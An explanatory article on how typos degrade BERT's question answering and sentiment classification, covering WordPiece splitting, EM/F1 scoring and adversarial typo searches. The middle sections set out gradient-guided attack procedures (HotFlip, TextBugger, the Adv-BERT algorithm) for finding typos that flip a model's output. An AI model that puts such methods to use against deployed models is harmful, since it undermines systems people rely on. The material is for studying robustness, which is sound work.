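# Typos and the Robustness of BERT on Question Answering Benchmarks

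## How BERT answers questions and how its answers are scored

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It turns text into numerical vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and a small extra layer can use those vectors for a task such as finding the answer to a question in an encyclopedia article. A question answering system built on BERT scored higher than people on the standard benchmark when the text was clean. Such systems do worse on misspelt text, and a single mistyped letter in a question can change the answer even if a person would hardly notice it. Researchers measure how much accuracy falls when the text contains typos, and look for training methods or spelling correctors that would reduce the loss. In this work, a typo is any small character-level error, such as an extra letter or a slip onto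 the wrong key. Most of the experiments on BERT date from 2019 to 2021.

### Questions with the answer in the text

In extractive question answering, a system receives a question and a passage and answers by selecting a span, which is a contiguous stretch of the passage. The model that selects the span is usually called the reader.

The best-known test of reading comprehension models is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). For example, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" has the answer "gravity", taken from a passage on meteorology in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The crowdworkers were encouraged to use their own words, and the web page they used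 disabled copying and pasting. In a sample of 192 questions, every one differed in vocabulary or syntax from the sentence that answered it.

Version 1.1, which most work on typos uses, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 questions in a test set that is not public. Every question has an answer in the passage, so a model can do well by choosing the span that looks most related to the question. To correct this weakness, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced version 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*, adding 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to look answerable. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, so the model should abstain. About half of the development questions in version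 2.0 are meant to be unanswerable, though a manual check of 100 of these found that 7% did have an answer.

Some experiments on typos use a smaller set, XQuAD. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) introduced it in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* to test whether models transfer from one language to another. They randomly chose 240 paragraphs, five from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD's development set, and had the paragraphs and their 1,190 questions translated into ten languages. Experiments on English typos need only the original English, which is ordinary SQuAD text. The average English question has 11.5 tokens (words and punctuation marks), the average passage 142.4 and the average answer 3.1. One mistyped word is therefore nearly a tenth of the average question but less than a hundredth of the average passage.

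### BERT as a reader

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The model's main task was to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, while BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Fine-tuning either model to answer questions means continuing its training on SQuAD's questions and answers, which changes all the parameters slightly.

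BERT takes as input a single sequence made up of a classification marker, the question, a separator marker and the passage. Its WordPiece tokenizer splits words into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position in the sequence and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. Every layer then recomputes each token's vector using information from all the other tokens. The vectors of the passage tokens therefore depend on the question, so an error in the question can change the location of the predicted answer in an error-free passage.

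Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds only two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E, each as long as BERT's own output vectors (768 numbers in BERT-base). Write Tᵢ for the output vector of token i. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends at a given token. During training, the parameters shift so as to raise the probabilities of the correct start and the correct end. To answer a new question, the system computes for every pair of positions

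score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j ≥ i

and returns the span with the highest score. The condition j ≥ i excludes spans that end before they begin. A passage of 142 tokens still leaves 10,153 candidates.

An invented example shows how small a change in the scores may alter the answer. Suppose a passage contains the words "about 7 million inhabitants". The start score is 4.4 for "7" and 4.1 for "about", the end score for "million" is 5.0, and all other scores are far lower. BERT selects "7 million", which totals 9.4, over "about 7 million", which totals 9.1. If a typo in the question lowers the start score of "7" by 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the answer becomes "about 7 million". This change is harmless, but if a span in another sentence had scored as close to "7 million", the same drop would have produced a wrong answer.

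For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the classification marker. Its score is S·C + E·C, where C is the marker's output vector. The system gives an answer only if the best real span's score exceeds this score by more than a threshold, which they set to maximise F1 on the development questions.

### Exact match and F1

Two measures of accuracy are standard on SQuAD, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If p is the fraction of the predicted words that also occur in the reference answer, and r the fraction of the reference words that occur in the prediction, then

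F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

and the score for a whole dataset is the average over its questions.

If the prediction is "about 7 million" and the reference is "7 million", exact match is 0 because the two differ by a word that is not an article. Two of the three predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. Swapping the prediction and reference gives the same exact match and F1. F1 counts shared words and does not measure meaning. The prediction "7 thousand" shares one of its two words with the reference and still scores 0.5, although it is wrong by a factor of a thousand. When a typo lowers a model's exact match by many points but its F1 by few, the usual reason is that the start or end of the answer has moved, but the averages alone cannot prove this.

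Development and test questions in SQuAD have at least three reference answers, because additional crowdworkers answered them, and a prediction is scored against the reference it matches best. If one reference had been "about 7 million", the prediction above would have earned full marks. The number of references therefore affects the score. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, report an F1 of 88.8 for BERT on SQuAD's development set and 84.7 on XQuAD's English questions, which come from that set. XQuAD keeps only the most frequent answer to each question, which probably accounts for part of the gap, so the drop caused by typos must be measured from the clean score on the same questions.

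On clean development questions from SQuAD 1.1, BERT-base scored 80.8 EM and 88.5 F1, and BERT-large scored 84.1 EM and 90.9 F1. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on the original test set at 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. People's answers differed mostly in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". A program that picked a random grammatical phrase from the passage scored 1.3 EM and 4.3 F1.

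Version 2.0 has a much higher baseline score. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0 under both measures, so a system that always abstains gets 48.9 F1 on the test set. If a typo makes a reader abstain, it loses the whole point on an answerable question and nothing on an unanswerable one, so the same number of lost points does not mean the same thing on the two versions.

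### A sentence classifier for comparison

Much of the interest in typos and question answering comes from a comparison with sentiment classification, in which a model decides whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable. The usual dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews that people labelled for sentiment. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) used its two-way form, with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. People also labelled the phrases inside each sentence, and those from the training sentences serve as further training examples. SST-2, the version in the GLUE collection of language tasks, has about 67,000 training examples because it includes such phrases.

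On SST-2, BERT receives a single sentence and no passage. The classifier multiplies C, the output vector of the classification marker, by a small matrix of weights with one row per label. It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities and predicts the label with the higher probability. The measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct labels, with no partial credit. BERT-base labelled 93.5% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly. Random guessing would get about half of them right but almost no answers right on SQuAD 1.1, so a fair comparison of the two tasks has to account for this difference.

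### Where the typos come from

Computer scientists have worked on correcting spelling since the 1960s, but they long paid little attention to how misspellings affect systems built for other purposes. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, date the change to the years after 2010, when text from social networks became plentiful, and partly credit a study of machine translation for the later surge of interest. In that study, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of talks and had several systems translate them into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One French system fell from 42.5 to 10.5 when two adjacent letters were swapped in every word of four letters or more, and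 to 8.3 when every word contained one mistyped letter. Even a careless typist makes far fewer errors than this, so the experiment showed that the systems were brittle but not how much ordinary errors would lower their scores.

Later work on BERT took over the method and most of the operations:

| Operation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | An extra character slips in | oh → ooh |
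| Deletion | A character drops out | school → schol |
| Swap | Two adjacent characters change places | noise → nosie |
| Keyboard substitution | A nearby key replaces the right one | noise → noide |
| Common misspelling | A frequent human error replaces the word | receive → recieve |

The categories overlap, since "recieve" is also a swap. Sun and colleagues call keyboard substitution "mistype" and add errors based on sound, such as "agg" for "egg".

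How the experimenters chose where to apply an operation matters more for interpreting a result than which operation they used. The simplest method is to choose at random. Ravichander and colleagues wrote a program that gives each word of a question a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by a neighbour in the same row of the keyboard. It turned "What has a Lama determined to do?" into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" Averaging the results over many questions shows how much a given rate of errors lowers the score, provided that users make errors of that sort.

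Researchers need examples of human errors to find out what sort of typos people make. Belinkov and Bisk had no noisy text with matching translations, so they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners, substituted them for the correct words in their own data, and called the result natural noise. Ravichander and colleagues use a similar list of Wikipedia misspellings but class it as synthetic, because the errors are no longer in the text where people made them. Sperduti and Moreo call such noise "hybrid". The stricter usage is more helpful: noise is natural if people made the errors while typing or editing the text in question, and synthetic if a program inserted them. Borrowed errors are still useful because they can include types that random generators miss. Of about 40 German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 34% reflected the sound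 of the word and 32% were missing letters, and their generators produced neither type.

To collect natural errors, Ravichander and colleagues asked three people to retype the XQuAD questions. The typists could see the original but not what they were typing. One typed "WHat has a Lama determied to do?", with a stray capital and a missing letter. About half of the retyped questions (51.6%) differed from the original by at least one character. The procedure produces too many slips of the kind people correct when they can see the screen, and too few misspellings of unfamiliar names, which people make when they have no original to copy.

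The remaining way is to search for adversarial typos, which are typos selected because they change the model's output. A program tries many candidates on the model and keeps those that make its answers worse. Each typo may look ordinary, and Sun and colleagues allowed only errors that are plausible on a keyboard. But the resulting score approximates the worst case for each question within the limits of the search, which a careless typist will seldom produce. With one such typo per question, BERT's exact match on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 80.4 to 23.6.

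## What a typo does to BERT's input

BERT receives only the number of each WordPiece token, or piece, in a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, not the letters themselves. A typo therefore starts causing problems before BERT computes anything, because one wrong letter can turn a word into a quite different list of pieces.

### How WordPiece splits a word

The tokenizer first cuts the text at spaces and punctuation marks. In the uncased version of BERT, which Sun and colleagues used, it also turns capitals into small letters, so the stray capital in "WHat" disappears and does no harm. A slip onto a punctuation key is worse because it cuts the word in two: "schoo;" becomes "schoo" and ";". WordPiece then handles each word separately:

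1. Start at the first letter of the word.
2. Look up everything from the current letter to the end of the word. If the vocabulary does not contain that string, drop its last letter and look again, until something matches.
3. Store the match as a piece and move to the letter after it. From the second piece on, search only the entries that begin with "##", the mark for the continuation of a word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the word. If at any point not even a single character matches, discard all the pieces and replace the whole word with one "unknown" token.

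The procedure is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest match at the current position and never goes back to try a shorter one that might lead to a better split.

The word "nature" is in the vocabulary, so the first lookup succeeds and the word stays whole. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the misspelling "natuee" as an example. WordPiece looks up "natuee", "natue" and "natu" without success and then finds "nat", which happens to be a word for a supporter of political independence. From the remaining "uee" it takes "##ue", and the last letter becomes "##e". Two examples from Sun and colleagues come out very differently from each other:

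| Word | Pieces |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |
| inspire | inspire |
| inspird | ins, ##pi, ##rd |
| robustness | robust, ##ness |
| robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s |

In "robustnesss", the extra letter comes after "robust" and "##ness", so WordPiece still finds both pieces and the error adds only a harmless "##s". In "inspird", the typo falls inside a word that BERT stores as a single piece. WordPiece finds no match for "inspird", "inspir", "inspi" or "insp", so it takes "ins", which is unrelated to the meaning of "inspired". Pieces that end before the typo usually survive, while the piece that contains it breaks up and WordPiece splits the rest of the word differently. Common words are affected most because BERT stores them whole, with no boundary inside the word to limit the damage.

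A typo usually changes how BERT splits a word into pieces. In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) removed one random letter from each noun in a collection of news text. About 78% of the nouns then had completely different pieces, and 77% had a different number of pieces. Before the deletion, only 28% of the nouns had more than one piece.

English typing errors hardly ever produce the unknown token in step 4. The vocabulary contains every English letter and every digit, both at the start of a word and as a continuation, so at worst a misspelt word is split into single letters. But if an emoji is typed directly after a word and the vocabulary lacks that emoji, WordPiece replaces the whole word with the unknown token, even if the word is spelt correctly. All such words get the same token, so BERT can interpret them only from the surrounding text. The pieces of "inspird" at least preserve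 the letters, although they also bring in misleading associations.

### From pieces to vectors

BERT looks up the learned vector for each piece independently of the pieces next to it, as El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) point out in *CharacterBERT*. The vector for "inspire" reflects all the training sentences that contained the word, and the typo replaces it with three other vectors. A piece's number contains no information about its spelling, but training seems to add some to its vector. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) reports that a small model, trained to spell out pieces from their vectors alone, recovered a surprising amount even for pieces it had not been trained on. This leaves open whether BERT can use such information to get from "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" back to "inspire".

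The sequence also becomes longer. The question comes before the passage in BERT's input, so two extra pieces in the question move every later token, including the whole passage, two places along and change its position vector. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two phrases with the same meaning. The further the word had moved, the less similar its vectors tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.29 over 2,181 pairs. The grammar around the words often differed too, so a uniform shift of two places probably matters less than this correlation suggests.

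The later layers then have to recover the word from its fragments and the surrounding words. Attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens, can combine information from the pieces of "inspird" and the rest of the sentence.

BERT often splits rare words even when they are spelt correctly. "Paracetamol", for example, becomes "para", "##ce", "##tam" and "##ol". Those four pieces appear together whenever someone writes "paracetamol", so BERT can learn what the combination means, but it has probably seldom or never seen "ins", "##pi", "##rd" together. The number of pieces does not seem to be the main problem, although the evidence for this comes from correctly spelt words. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024), BERT's estimates of how similar two words are tended to be more accurate when a split word had many pieces than when it had few, even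 though the finer splits more often divided the word incorrectly.

Sun and colleagues offer the bad split as "one explanation" of BERT's sensitivity to typos, and they tested it only indirectly. They trained two recurrent networks, an older type of model, to classify the same film-review sentences. One used a ready-made vector for each whole word, and the other also used vectors for short sequences of letters. When tested on sentences with one typo each, the first network lost 6.4 points of accuracy and the second lost 5.9. BERT lost 22.6 points, but this comparison is unfair to it because they had chosen the typos to mislead BERT, not the other two models. The experiment is compatible with the explanation but gives it little support.

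### The broken link between question and passage

In question answering, a typo in the question also removes the match between a word and its intact copy in the passage. Without the typo, both copies start from the same learned vector and differ only in the vectors for position and for belonging to the question or passage, which makes it easy for attention to connect them.

In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) studied how much BERT relies on such matches by fine-tuning BERT-base on SQuAD and using gradients to estimate how much each passage word contributed to the answer at each layer. Words that also occurred in the question made up 22.9% of the five most important passage words in the first layer and, after an uneven decline, 12.0% in the last. Between the same two layers, the share of words from the answer itself rose from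 27.0% to 34.6%. BERT thus seems to find the relevant part of the passage in early layers, partly through shared words, and to identify the answer in later ones.

A typo that breaks the match between a question word and the passage matters less when more of the other words still match. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter et al., 2019) discusses the SQuAD question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The answer is "detention", which the passage describes as one of the most common punishments in schools in several countries, including the UK and Ireland. If "common" is misspelled, BERT can still use "UK" and "Ireland" to find the right sentence.

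In an invented example, the passage is "The museum opened in 1911. The library opened in 1923." and the question is "When did the library open?" Only "library" favours 1923 over 1911, because the rest of the question fits both sentences equally well. If the user types "libraty" and BERT cannot recover the word, it loses its main basis for giving the two years different start scores, and some accidental preference may decide the answer. A typo in "open" would do much less harm, because both sentences are about an opening and "library" still identifies the right one.

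Ramnath and colleagues did not test typos, so this account of the errors is an inference from their measurements. BERT does not always need an exact match, since it answers many questions whose wording differs from the passage. It could do the same with a misspelt word if its layers restored enough of the word's meaning.

### Whether the layers repair the word

The usual way to check whether BERT has repaired a typo is to compare its internal vector for the misspelt word with its vector for the correct one. This comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

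There is little evidence on BERT itself, and none of it follows a typo from layer to layer. Burdick and colleagues examined pairs of words that people had rated as perfect synonyms. The average similarity in BERT's last layer was 0.76, but "completly" and "totally" reached only 0.51, and "approximatly" and "around" 0.54. They conclude that BERT does particularly badly on misspellings. However, these pairs compare a misspelt word with a synonym instead of its own correct form, and the correctly spelt "fervor" and "enthusiasm" scored similarly low, at 0.52. The words also appeared alone, without a sentence for context.

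Sperduti and Moreo describe a better comparison, made in French by Benamar and colleagues (2022), who paired misspelt words from real texts with their correct forms and tested two French versions of BERT. The average similarity between the two forms was 0.39 for medical texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.19 for legal texts. These figures are low, but they do not measure how well the models would have performed on a task that used the words.

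Researchers have studied repair in more detail in later generative models, which predict each word from only the text before it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and either split them artificially, with the spelling intact, or introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer they checked whether the vector of the word's last piece was closer to the original word than to any other entry in the vocabulary. This was true of more than 80% of the correctly spelt words at the best layer, around the fifteenth, compared with about 40% of the words with typos. A third of the misspelt words never matched at any layer. Since the model can evidently put split words back together, the lower rate for typos must come largely from the wrong letters and the odd pieces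 they produce.

Other work has looked for the parts of the network that repair typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families definitions such as "a young swan" and asked them to name the word. They then searched for neurons, the units in a layer's feed-forward part, that were more active when the definition contained a typo than when it had none, even if the clean text was split into different tokens. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference "typo neurons". Switching these off in the smallest Gemma model lowered its accuracy on definitions with a typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons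 are not used only for typos.

The evidence for attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that specialize in typos is even weaker. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the supposed typo heads. Tsuji and colleagues also concede that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb.

They conclude from the position of the neurons that the middle layers repair typos using the wider context. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested the role of context directly and found almost none. They scrambled the inner letters of long words in SQuAD text, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and blanked out some or all of the surrounding words. In three Llama 3 models, recovery was nearly perfect by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled.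 When all of them were scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Blanking out the context changed these results very little. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found only slightly lower rates without context.

The direct test deserves more weight than an inference from where neurons are located, but it used only words of at least ten letters, and scrambling keeps every letter. A short word with a wrong letter gives fewer clues to the intended word, so context may matter more there. BERT can also use the words after the typo, which these models cannot.

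In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) examine how a model joins the pieces of a word. They artificially split correctly spelt words and copied internal vectors from one run of Llama2-7B into another. Across many pairs that shared their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying the output of attention in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two words' vectors. For pairs that shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the feed-forward part closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in the identity of the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

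The model sometimes failed to recover a word even when most of its letters stayed together. It recovered "advanced" from "ad" + "vanced" but not from "advance" + "d", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. BERT puts "##" before pieces that continue a word, which should make this mistake less likely.

All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined went through the same two steps. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating their vectors needed one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each position needed five to ten. BERT was not among the twelve, but it also learns a vector for each position, and BERT-base has only 12 layers. If it also needs five to ten layers, a misspelt question word would regain its meaning only after the early layers, where Ramnath and colleagues found that shared words matter most. That would help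 explain why typos in questions do so much harm, but this conjecture would need to be tested on BERT itself.

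## Searching for the typo that changes the answer

Some typos harm BERT much more than others, so researchers have written programs that search for the most harmful ones. These programs cannot try every combination. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, counted 431,842,320 versions of the sentence "the movie was miserable" with at most one typo per word, even though they left the first and last letters of each word alone. A search program therefore has to guess which typos are worth trying. Sun and colleagues based the guess on BERT's gradients, as earlier attacks on other models had done.

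### Gradients as a guide

A model's loss measures how far its output is from the correct answer. The gradient shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if the numbers in the input changed slightly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to attack a network that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four categories. Each letter enters this network as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the letter's place in the alphabet. Replacing letter a with letter b therefore changes the loss J by roughly

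ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for the two letters at that position. One gradient computation yields all these derivatives, so the program can estimate the effect of every possible replacement without trying any of them. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the South African township of Soweto made the network switch from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When the program could alter up to 10% of the characters, it got the network to choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than nine articles in ten.

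Jones and colleagues point out that a gradient search over letters is impossible with BERT, because its input consists of word pieces and different typos split a word into different numbers of pieces. The gradient can still show which word BERT is sensitive to, but the program has to try the typos in that word one by one.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used gradients to rank the words of a text by how strongly the classifier's confidence in the correct label depended on each. Starting with the top word, it tried five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or a neighbour on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It kept the change that lowered the confidence most and continued down the ranking until the label changed. For commercial services whose gradients are not available,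 it deleted words one at a time and ranked them by how much the confidence changed. On long film reviews, the gradient version fooled a recurrent network 86.7% of the time by changing 6.9% of the words, whereas changing 10% of the words at random worked 0.8% of the time.

### The algorithm of *Adv-BERT*

Sun and colleagues applied a similar procedure to BERT-base, with typos that a person could make on a keyboard. For a text with the correct answer y, the program does the following:

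1. Split the text into pieces and compute the gradient of the loss at the vector of each piece, G(wᵢ) = ∇L(wᵢ, y).
2. Choose the piece whose gradient has the largest norm, the one with the smallest norm, or a random one, depending on the experiment. Go back from the piece to the whole word.
3. Generate typos for this word.
4. Run BERT on the text with each typo in turn. If the prediction changes, stop.
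5. If no typo changes the prediction, keep the most damaging one and return to step 1, up to a limit of K rounds.

The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a piece's vector moves by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about G·δ, which cannot exceed the norm of G times the length of δ. A large norm therefore means a small change at this piece could raise the loss a lot. But a typo makes a large change, replacing the vector with one or more quite different ones, which may lie in a direction that does not raise the loss. The norm is only a guess about where to look, so step 4 checks it.

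The earlier invented question, "When did the library open?", illustrates the procedure. Suppose the norms are 0.9 for "library", 0.5 for "when", 0.4 for "open", 0.2 for "did" and 0.1 for "the". The largest-gradient search picks "library" and tries "librarry" and "libary", but BERT still answers 1923. It then tries "libraty", BERT answers 1911, and the search stops. The smallest-gradient search picks "the" and tries "yhe", "th" and "hte". If BERT answers 1923 every time and K is 1, the search fails and the question still counts as correct.

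Step 3 uses the five operations described earlier, plus misspellings based on sound. Insertions include stray spaces, and slips onto a neighbouring key can produce digits, as in "0wn" for "own". The published pseudocode differs from the steps above, apparently by mistake. It runs BERT on the previous version of the text instead of the version with the new typo, and it never updates the best score, so it would keep the last typo it tried instead of the most damaging one.

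### Accuracy on film reviews

The table gives BERT's accuracy on the development sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in per cent:

| Maximum typos (K) | Largest gradient | Random word | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

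A single typo lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.9 points when it was in the word with the largest gradient, but by only 1.2 when it was in the word with the smallest. The gradient norm is therefore a good indicator of which words the classification depends on. A second table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 70.3 instead of 69.0 for one typo in the largest-gradient word, which matches the loss of 22.6 points that Sun and colleagues mention in their text. The difference is about 11 of the 872 sentences and does not affect the conclusion.

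From the seventh round on, the largest-gradient search made no further progress. Sun and colleagues explain that the words with the largest gradients already contained typos by then, and the program kept returning to them. *TextBugger* avoids this problem by ranking the words once and going down the list. Random choice also reaches new words, and from seven typos on it did more damage than choosing by gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that an attacker combine random and gradient-based choice.

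The figure of 53.0% is therefore a limit of this particular search, and BERT can do much worse. In general, if B(x) is the set of all permitted misspellings of a text x, and a search finds one of them, a(x), then

accuracy on a(x) ≥ accuracy on the worst member of B(x)

because the search may miss a typo that would have fooled the model. More thorough searches show how large the gap is. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried every permitted one-letter change in every word of at least four letters, apart from function words such as "the". The accuracy of their BERT classifier fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one typo and 24.6% with two. Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word and reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 93.8% to 8.7%, although their program tried only a small sample of the possible typos.

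### Which kinds of typo do most harm

Sun and colleagues also ran the search on the film reviews with one kind of typo at a time. Slips onto a neighbouring key did the most damage and insertions the least. They attribute this to WordPiece tokenization, in which an insertion such as "applee" often leaves most of the word's pieces intact, while a slip can produce a rare string such as "9wn".

Pruthi and colleagues found a different order. With one typo per sentence, insertions brought BERT down to 46.2%, keyboard slips to 54.3%, deletions to 59.2% and swaps to 64.1%. They explain that insertions give the search more options. If the first and last letters must stay in place, "inspire" has four possible swaps, five deletions, a few dozen keyboard slips and about 150 insertions. Pruthi and colleagues allowed any letter to be inserted anywhere inside the word, while Sun and colleagues allowed only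 insertions that are plausible on a keyboard, which leaves far fewer. Sun and colleagues do not report how many typos of each kind their program tried, so their ranking may partly reflect these numbers. A search can rank one kind of typo as the most harmful because there are more of them to try, even if a single typo of that kind is no worse than any other.

The ranking also depends on the script. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most such attacks assume an alphabet. Typing Japanese also produces other errors, for example when the software converts the input into the wrong characters.

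### Whether the typos mislead other models

Typos that fool BERT do not necessarily make a sentence hard to classify. For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained two recurrent networks with ready-made word vectors called GloVe. On clean sentences, these networks scored 85.4% and 85.7%, well behind BERT. With up to five typos per sentence in the largest-gradient words, they still scored 75.8% and 76.4%, while BERT dropped to 53.6%. Most of the sentences must therefore still have contained enough evidence for even weaker models to find the correct label.

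Sun and colleagues also conclude that information about letters makes a model more robust, but the network that had this information did better by only half a point, or about four of the 872 sentences.

### What "random" means here

As the algorithm is written, only the word is random in the middle column of the table. The program tries the typos it has generated for that word until one changes the prediction, so the column does not show the effect of ordinary typing errors.

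Suppose each possible typo in a word has a 5% chance of changing the prediction, independently of the others. A single accidental typo then changes the prediction 5% of the time, but a program that tries 20 typos has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that does.

The program must have selected typos that pushed BERT towards the wrong label, because accuracy in this condition fell to 39.3%. Typos that only destroyed information would have reduced BERT to guessing between two labels, which gives about 50% accuracy. Sun and colleagues do mention "random modification" at one point, but given this result, the phrase can't mean that there was no search.

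For comparison, *Noisy Text Data* added typos without any search. Replacing 5% of all characters in SST-2 with neighbouring keys, or five typos in a 100-character sentence, lowered BERT's F1 on the sentiment labels from 0.89 to 0.80. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, up to five typos in random words lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 60.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because *Noisy Text Data* also put typos into the training sentences, so BERT could adapt to them, but the difference is in the expected direction.

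The effect of the search is clearest in experiments that also test fully random typos. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to chat models. On school mathematics problems, four typos chosen by gradient and trial lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 27.1%. Four typos with the word, letter and error all chosen at random lowered it only to 39.2%. For Gemma-7B, the searched typos lowered accuracy from 39.9% to 29.8%, while random typos had no measurable effect.

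The gradient adds more to the search when the program may change fewer words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) attacked BERT with synonyms instead of typos and always looked for the best substitute for each word. It compared going through the words in order of gradient norm with going through them in random order, and let the program continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. On short film reviews, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, both orders succeeded 53.4% of the time. With two other sources of synonyms, the gradient order was ahead by 2 and 8 points. The results of Sun and colleagues fit this pattern, since the gradient helps a great deal when the program may make only one typo and its advantage is gone by the seventh.

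### Whether people notice the typos

Sun and colleagues asked ten people to look for typos in 100 of the film-review sentences, giving them three seconds per sentence. When each sentence had one typo, participants detected an error in 15.9 sentences on average if it was in the largest-gradient word, 19.8 if it was in the smallest-gradient word and 20.0 if it was in a random word. With up to five typos per sentence, the averages were 18.8, 41.3 and 45.6, in the same order.

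Sun and colleagues conclude that people and BERT are sensitive to different typos. They suggest that the words with the smallest gradients are often very common ones, such as "the" and "it", in which people easily notice a mistake. The error in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd to a person but does not change BERT's prediction. This does not easily explain why people noticed slightly more typos in the random words, which are less often so common.

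The large differences at five typos probably have a simpler cause, which is that sentences from the largest-gradient condition contain fewer misspelt words than the others, so people have less to notice. The program stops as soon as the prediction changes, which in this condition often happens after one typo, and it also tends to return to words it has already misspelt. The comparison is fair only at one typo, where the gap is about four sentences in 100.

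The test also measured whether people noticed the errors, not whether they still understood the sentences. Other experiments suggest they would have understood them. Pruthi and colleagues found that the sentiment was still recognisable in 48 of 50 reviews with typos that had fooled the classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged reviews. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the originals. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that participants' median accuracy on news articles fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. None of these tests used SQuAD questions, where a single word may decide what the question is about.

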